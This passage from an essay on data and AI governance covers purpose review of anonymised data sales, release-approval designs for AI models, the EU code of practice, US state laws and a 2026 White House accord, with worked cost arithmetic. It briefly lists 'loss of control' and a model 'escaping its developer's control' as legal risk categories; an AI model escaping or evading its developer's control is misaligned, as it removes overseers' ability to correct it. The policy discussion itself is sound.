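The other part of governance deals with harms that epsilon doesn't measure, including harms to groups. Against these harms, Seeman and Susser want regulation to ensure that differential privacy isn't the only protection. They cite legal scholars who are trying to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable inferences about populations. A regulator could use such a distinction to forbid neighbourhood pricing while allowing the city to use the same count for its clinic.

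A public register would make the mathematical guarantee easier to check. In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed an Epsilon Registry, where organisations would disclose the epsilon values they use and how they chose them. Apple's users could then have found out its daily privacy allowance without waiting for researchers to take the software apart. But a register of epsilons would not change any premise of the argument. The hospital's entry would show an excellent epsilon of 1, and residents could not learn about the insurers from that number.

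Yew and colleagues suggest building purpose limits into the software, so that operators could restrict how long people can use the data, how often, and for which calculations. Some experimental systems for computing on several organisations' data already check each query against preset rules. The hospital could allow counts by disease but not by neighbourhood. That rule would stop both the insurer and the city's clinic planners, because software can't determine why someone wants a calculation.

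Their broader proposal concerns *system subjects*, the people a system affects whether or not their data went into it. A company that anonymised its data would be exempt from the usual duties only if it accepted a duty to these people. This is close to what the residents needed, because deleting the names would no longer be enough to exempt the company. It is less clear what the company would owe the residents when another household across the river gains from the same figures.

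Someone would also have to find out how the company used the data. Yew and colleagues see a role for regulators that regularly collect non-public information from businesses, as some agencies already do. They discuss a proposal to demand stronger evidence from companies that cite privacy when withholding data from a regulator. They also want security experts to search draft privacy laws for loopholes, as they would search software for flaws.

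Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, would start earlier, with the threat model, which sets out whom a design must guard against. They criticize designers for often trusting powerful platforms and governments, as Apple did in its plan to scan photos. They conclude that people need a real opportunity to object to such plans, and that designers should judge their tools against a broad idea of privacy that is based on human rights and includes harm to groups.

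If the hospital's technicians had treated the buyer as a possible threat, they might have asked what an insurer could do with accurate, anonymous figures. They could then have warned the board, but its existing rules might still have required it to approve the sale. A wider threat model therefore leaves the argument's premises in place unless someone can act on the risks identified.

### Who could speak for the neighbourhood

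In most of these arrangements, an official or data owner has to guess what the affected people would want. A tribe like the Havasupai can decide for itself by passing a law that requires its consent to each study. It could then refuse for any reason, not just the risk of identification, so removing names would not be enough to meet its objections.

This works best where a group has members, a government and some control over access to what researchers want. The 2,000 residents of the invented district have none of these. They became a group only when the data company drew its map. Their city council could speak for them, but it also represents the people across the river, and it may want the figures for its clinic.

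Yew and colleagues mention data cooperatives, which could let people negotiate together for more openness about how companies use their data. A cooperative of the hospital's patients might go further and demand a ban on insurance uses. Residents who had never been patients would have no data to bargain with, though they would benefit if the patients took their interests into account.

Funders can make researchers consider how a study might affect people outside it. Since 2020, applicants for certain AI grants at Stanford University have had to describe how their project could harm society and what they would do about it. A panel has to approve the answer before the university releases the money. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said the process had influenced the design of their project.

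Stanford's review is tied to the grant, so it still applies when names are removed from the data. It also covers more than an ordinary American ethics board's review. But the panel can only imagine what the public would say, and a data company that funds its own work never has to go through this review.

### The cost of reviewing purpose

Asking somebody to judge purposes is useful only if they judge fairly well. Suppose a hundred hospitals propose sales with the names deleted. Half of the sales would each do a net good of 6, and the others a net harm of 3, the same amounts as in the worked example. Approving them all yields 50 × 6 − 50 × 3 = 150. If a reviewer judges a share a of each kind correctly, the result is

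50 × 6a − 50 × 3(1 − a) = 450a − 150

which is better than approving everything only when a is above two-thirds. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time achieves 210. If each project would run for ten years and the review takes up the first of them, this falls to 189. A delay of just under three years would cancel the whole benefit of the review.

The kind of mistake reviewers make also matters. A reviewer who stops every harmful sale but also refuses 30 of the 50 useful ones achieves 120, less than with no review. Another who approves all the useful sales but stops only ten of the harmful ones achieves 180. With these figures, too much caution lowers the total more than too little, though the opposite would be true if most proposals were harmful.

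Reviews can delay research significantly, as the wait for patient records at Washington University showed. Under the European Health Data Space, access bodies have three months to decide on a complete application and can extend this by another three. There is little evidence on how many useful projects such reviews prevent, partly because researchers who expect a long wait may never apply.

Data owners have a reason to be too cautious. Ritchie and Tava note that refusing to share data may seem neutral to the owner even though it harms others. People are more likely to blame a hospital if its records reach an insurer than if a cancer study never takes place. An owner who earns money from access has a reason to be too lenient. An independent reviewer would have neither incentive, but might know less about the data or about insurance. Green and Ritchie cite Britain's statistics regulator, which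 found that organisations vary in their commitment to the Five Safes when another public body imposes it on them.

Reviewers may also approve the use that people fear. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite UK Biobank, a large British store of volunteers' health data, which shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies. UK Biobank required applicants to show that they were doing health research in the public interest, so these companies had passed a review of purpose. Approving them wasn't necessarily a mistake, since an insurer can do useful research on disease. But a company may later use what it learns from an approved study to help set prices, and a reviewer who reads only the application can't track that.

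## Keeping other objections open when an AI model is released

Research data services at least ask what a study is for. When an AI model passes its developer's tests for weapons and hacking, the developer usually sells it for almost every other purpose at once, so passing those tests nearly settles the whole decision. Four changes to the approval could keep other objections open. They differ in who can object and how much useful work they delay.

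### Listing the harms that remain

The mildest change would require the developer, before each release, to publish the harms it expects the model to cause even if every safeguard works, and its reasons for accepting them. For a model that handles office work better than the last one, the developer might write that customers will probably cut some clerical jobs, that it accepts this because three rivals sell similar models, and that it would reconsider if the model could complete 60% of paid freelance projects.

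The 60% is the most useful part of the entry. Anthropic has set no such figure, so critics can't hold the company to anything.

The list can't stop a release by itself, because the developer could accept every harm on it and release the model immediately. But safeguards backfire only if nobody with power over the remaining harm acts on it, and sometimes people fail to act because they don't know about the harm. A labour ministry that learns of the expected job losses three months ahead can start arranging retraining.

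Developers' lawyers would prefer a vague list, because anyone harmed later could quote a specific one in court. American securities law protects companies from some lawsuits over honest forecasts, and a similar rule could protect developers who make these estimates.

### Approving particular uses or users

A regulator or developer could instead approve a model only for named uses or customers, and require a fresh application for anything else. Anthropic already restricts Mythos to named customers. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends more "Know Your Customer" checks, scaled to the risk. Banks run similar checks on clients to prevent money laundering.

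Approving uses rather than users would cover more harms but be harder to enforce. A clinic that reminds patients about appointments and a lender that targets people likely to overborrow may make similar requests, since both need a model that writes persuasive letters. The approver would mostly have to rely on customers' promises and occasional audits.

The number of customers is another obstacle. If a model has a million business customers and each application takes 15 minutes to read, reading them all takes 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 140 people. Spending ten hours on each of the largest 1% would be a year's work for about 56 people. That would cover the customers who can affect the most people, but would miss a three-person company running a fraud. If every customer had to apply, large companies would find applying easier than their smaller competitors would, which would add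 to the concentration of power.

### Approvals that run out

An approval can also be temporary. If it expires after six months, the developer must make its case again and can't rely on a lack of proven harm. This helps when harms are hard to trace, because a regulator that has to withdraw an approval must first show that something has gone wrong.

The worked example shows roughly what expiry is worth. In that example, the safeguarded project has a benefit of 12 and a remaining harm A of 1, so the result depends on harm B, which nobody had objected to. Suppose a model will be in use for two years, and B over that time is equally likely to be 5 or 14, but nobody can tell which before the release. After six months the approval expires, and a reviewer who has seen the model in use decides whether it stays on sale.

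If B is 5, the model produces a net benefit of 6 over the two years. If B is 14, it produces a net harm of 3, a quarter of which (0.75) comes in the first six months.

| Arrangement | Result if B is 5 | Result if B is 14 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent approval | 6 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Expiry, reviewer always right | 6 | −0.75 | 2.6 |
| Expiry, reviewer right 80% of the time | 5.1 | −1.2 | 1.95 |
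| Expiry, but the developer has published the model's files | 6 | −3 | 1.5 |

A reviewer who is right with probability a achieves 3.375a − 0.75 on average, which beats permanent approval only when a is above two-thirds.

Customers may also hesitate to build on a model that could be withdrawn. If that lowers the benefit from 12 to 11, the reviewer who is right 80% of the time achieves only about 1.3, and permanent approval would be better.

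Expiry can also fail if the harm comes early. Suppose employers cut jobs as soon as they get the model, so that half of the larger B, or 7, occurs in the first six months. By the time of the review, the total is 3 − 0.25 − 7 = −4.25. The remaining 18 months would be worth 9 − 0.75 − 7 = 1.25, so withdrawing the model then would make things worse.

### Why nobody can withdraw published files

The last row of the table describes an open-weight model, which its developer can't switch off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. A regulator could order download sites to remove the files, but wouldn't know who already had them. By then, some people would have altered the model and shared it under another name.

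Careful companies would probably stop using a withdrawn model because of the legal and reputational risk, but criminals would keep using it. The withdrawal order would therefore remove much of the benefit and leave most of the harm from misuse, which could be worse than no order.

If a model's files will be published, the approver has to hear every objection beforehand. A developer could first offer the model only on its own computers, then publish the files after the approval is renewed once or twice. Researchers who need their own copy would have to wait, and the files might be stolen in the meantime. But a year of hosted use would give people time to notice harms while someone could still switch the model off.

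### An objector the developer did not choose

Under the fourth design, an independent body could object to a release on grounds the developer had not chosen. It also needs to have different concerns from the developer's, because an outside laboratory that only retests a biology filter does nothing about job losses.

A law could give a labour ministry, a competition authority and a privacy regulator 60 days each to object to a model's release. Each would have to name the harm, give its evidence and say what change would satisfy it. The developer might then meet the labour ministry's objection with another narrow safeguard, but this would not satisfy the privacy regulator.

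Microsoft proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, so someone outside the company could delay a release. But the tests would cover safety and robustness standards, so a model that met them would presumably be released whatever its other effects. Microsoft also suggests legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. If the law banned a capability outright, a company could not make it legal by adding a better filter.

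### What Europe's code requires

The European Union has a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what a developer must do before a release:

1. Identify the *systemic risks* from the model, meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities.
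2. Analyse each one.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

Returning to the first step is a useful protection. A developer that adds a biology filter has to ask again which risks the model poses, rather than only retest for biology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the process repeats until every identified risk is acceptable.

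To identify risks, the developer works from a fixed list that covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation, but must also look for risks outside it. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI, explains that this wider search covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society's well-being, including harm to democratic processes. Developers must consider past incidents and monitor the model after release. This is the closest any current rule comes to requiring a developer to look for harms that nobody has raised.

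The legal meaning of "systemic" makes the search narrower than it sounds. In a statement published alongside the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting explain that the risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a new model makes it cheap to sort millions of people by their political views, but last year's models could already do this, the harm may be serious without being a systemic risk.

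The developer also decides which risks are acceptable. It has to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" governments and other outsiders influence its decision, so it seems free to answer that they don't. It reports to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, but doesn't need the office's approval to release a model. Independent evaluators must test the model, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. One applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator, and the other if the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Under the second exemption, a problem that evaluators missed in the first model could carry over to the next, which no independent evaluator would have to test.

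The AI Act itself is stronger. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could act even against a developer that had fully followed it. It is less certain that the Commission would notice a reason to act. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and expected the code to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

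The code sets no expiry date for approvals, but developers must reassess their procedures at least every 12 months, and sooner if a safeguard becomes materially less effective. A developer that loosened its biology filter after a release, as Anthropic did in August 2026, might therefore have to reassess early.

### State laws in America

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but no official has to approve the release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow the published framework.

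The law resembles the first design, but it covers few harms. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and if the model contributes in one of a few ways, such as by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Job losses spread over thousands of employers don't count, however large the total.

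The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given the state grounds to stop a release even if the developer had followed its own framework, though again only to prevent disasters. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

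### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company puts controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, including controls for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

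The last three layers all examine the controls in the first. An auditor who thought a company had overlooked surveillance could still report that its controls worked perfectly. The accord lets more people object, but it doesn't clearly expand the grounds on which they can do so.

In December the companies agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

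| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could release several models before the first audit ends. The commitment on board meetings is even looser, since the companies "will aim to" have the committees meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

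Nobody outside a company can use the accord to stop a release. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it, although President Trump considers it morally binding. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

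In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. Outside audits could also give directors information they would not otherwise get. Duball mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An auditor reporting to the board would have made those concerns harder to ignore.

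| Rules | Who can stop a release? | On what grounds? | Does meeting a technical standard end the inquiry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | The developer, or the Commission under the Act | Systemic risks, including some the developer has to find for itself | Not legally, though the developer makes the first judgement |
| California's law | The developer | Its own framework for catastrophic risks | Largely, if it publishes its framework and follows it |
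| New York's law, from 2027 | The developer | Much the same as in California | Largely |
| White House accord | The developer, including its board | Failures of the developer's own controls | Largely, because the audits examine those controls |

Courts are another check. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack under a California computer fraud law. Plaintiffs can sue over a harm the developer didn't list in advance, but they usually have to wait until it has happened.

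### Problems that nobody has seen yet

All these rules work best for harms that someone can describe. In his post listing hidden AI safety problems, Wei Dai suggests telling decision-makers that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. If so, deploying an AI just because the visible problems look solved would be very risky.

A rule can't refuse every model that might have an unseen problem, because any model might. But it could require a serious search for new problems. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* complained in their statement on it that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following the latest advances and working out what they meant for the office. They recommended a special unit for this.

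A regulator could also estimate how much a search has missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Two teams look for problems separately. If the first finds 20, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's problems. It has probably found about half of all the problems, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. A regulator might allow a wide release only when the estimated number remaining is below some limit.

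The method works badly for the problems Dai worries about. It assumes that a problem one team misses is no harder for the other to find. If both teams have the same training, they may both miss another ten problems, and the estimate will still be 30. Choosing historians or trade unionists for the second team would help, though there may be some problems that nobody would find. A high estimate is still a good reason to delay the release, but a low one is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

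A rule could also require more evidence for decisions that are harder to reverse. A developer might offer a model to 1,000 customers for three months, then to 50,000, and only then to everyone. A new kind of problem at one stage would delay the next. Publishing the model's files would need the most evidence because nobody can undo it. Such a rule would delay most models without blocking them, and give unknown problems some time to appear while relatively few people were exposed. Slow harms, such as the gradual concentration of wealth, would probably not show up in three months.

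### The case against broad vetoes

A body that can object to a model's release on any ground can also hide its real reason for objecting. For example, if the US government had held a broad veto over releases during its dispute with Anthropic about military use, it could have blocked the company's next model until Anthropic gave in, while citing job losses as the reason.

A duty to publish reasons and a right of appeal would make this harder but would not prevent it entirely, especially if officials could cite national security without giving details, as they did against Fable 5.

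Vetoes also keep tools from people who would use them for protection. A model that finds software flaws helps hospitals repair their systems as well as criminals break into them. If criminals can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, refusing to release the better one mostly hurts the hospitals. The extra filter on Fable 5 similarly hindered programmers with harmless requests, though to a lesser degree.

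If a developer refuses to release a model, customers may go to a rival. In the worked example, the safeguarded project has a result of −3 when B is 14. Suppose a rival sells a similar model with a weaker safeguard that leaves A at 5, for a result of 12 − 5 − 14 = −7. If the developer's refusal sends everyone to the rival with probability q, refusing has an average result of −7q. That is worse than releasing the model if q is above three-sevenths, or about 43%.

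This objection is strongest against a veto that binds one company. A law that covers every developer selling in a large market leaves customers there with fewer alternatives, though it can't stop them from downloading a foreign open-weight model. The law would also spread the damage from a bad refusal across the whole market.

A legislature could reduce the damage from pretexts by letting the independent body delay a release but not refuse it. If a model stays in use for two years and does a net good of 6, an unjustified 60-day delay would lose about 0.5 of that good. If the model turned out to do harm of 3 instead, the delay would prevent only about 0.25 of that harm, unless other regulators used the time to act.
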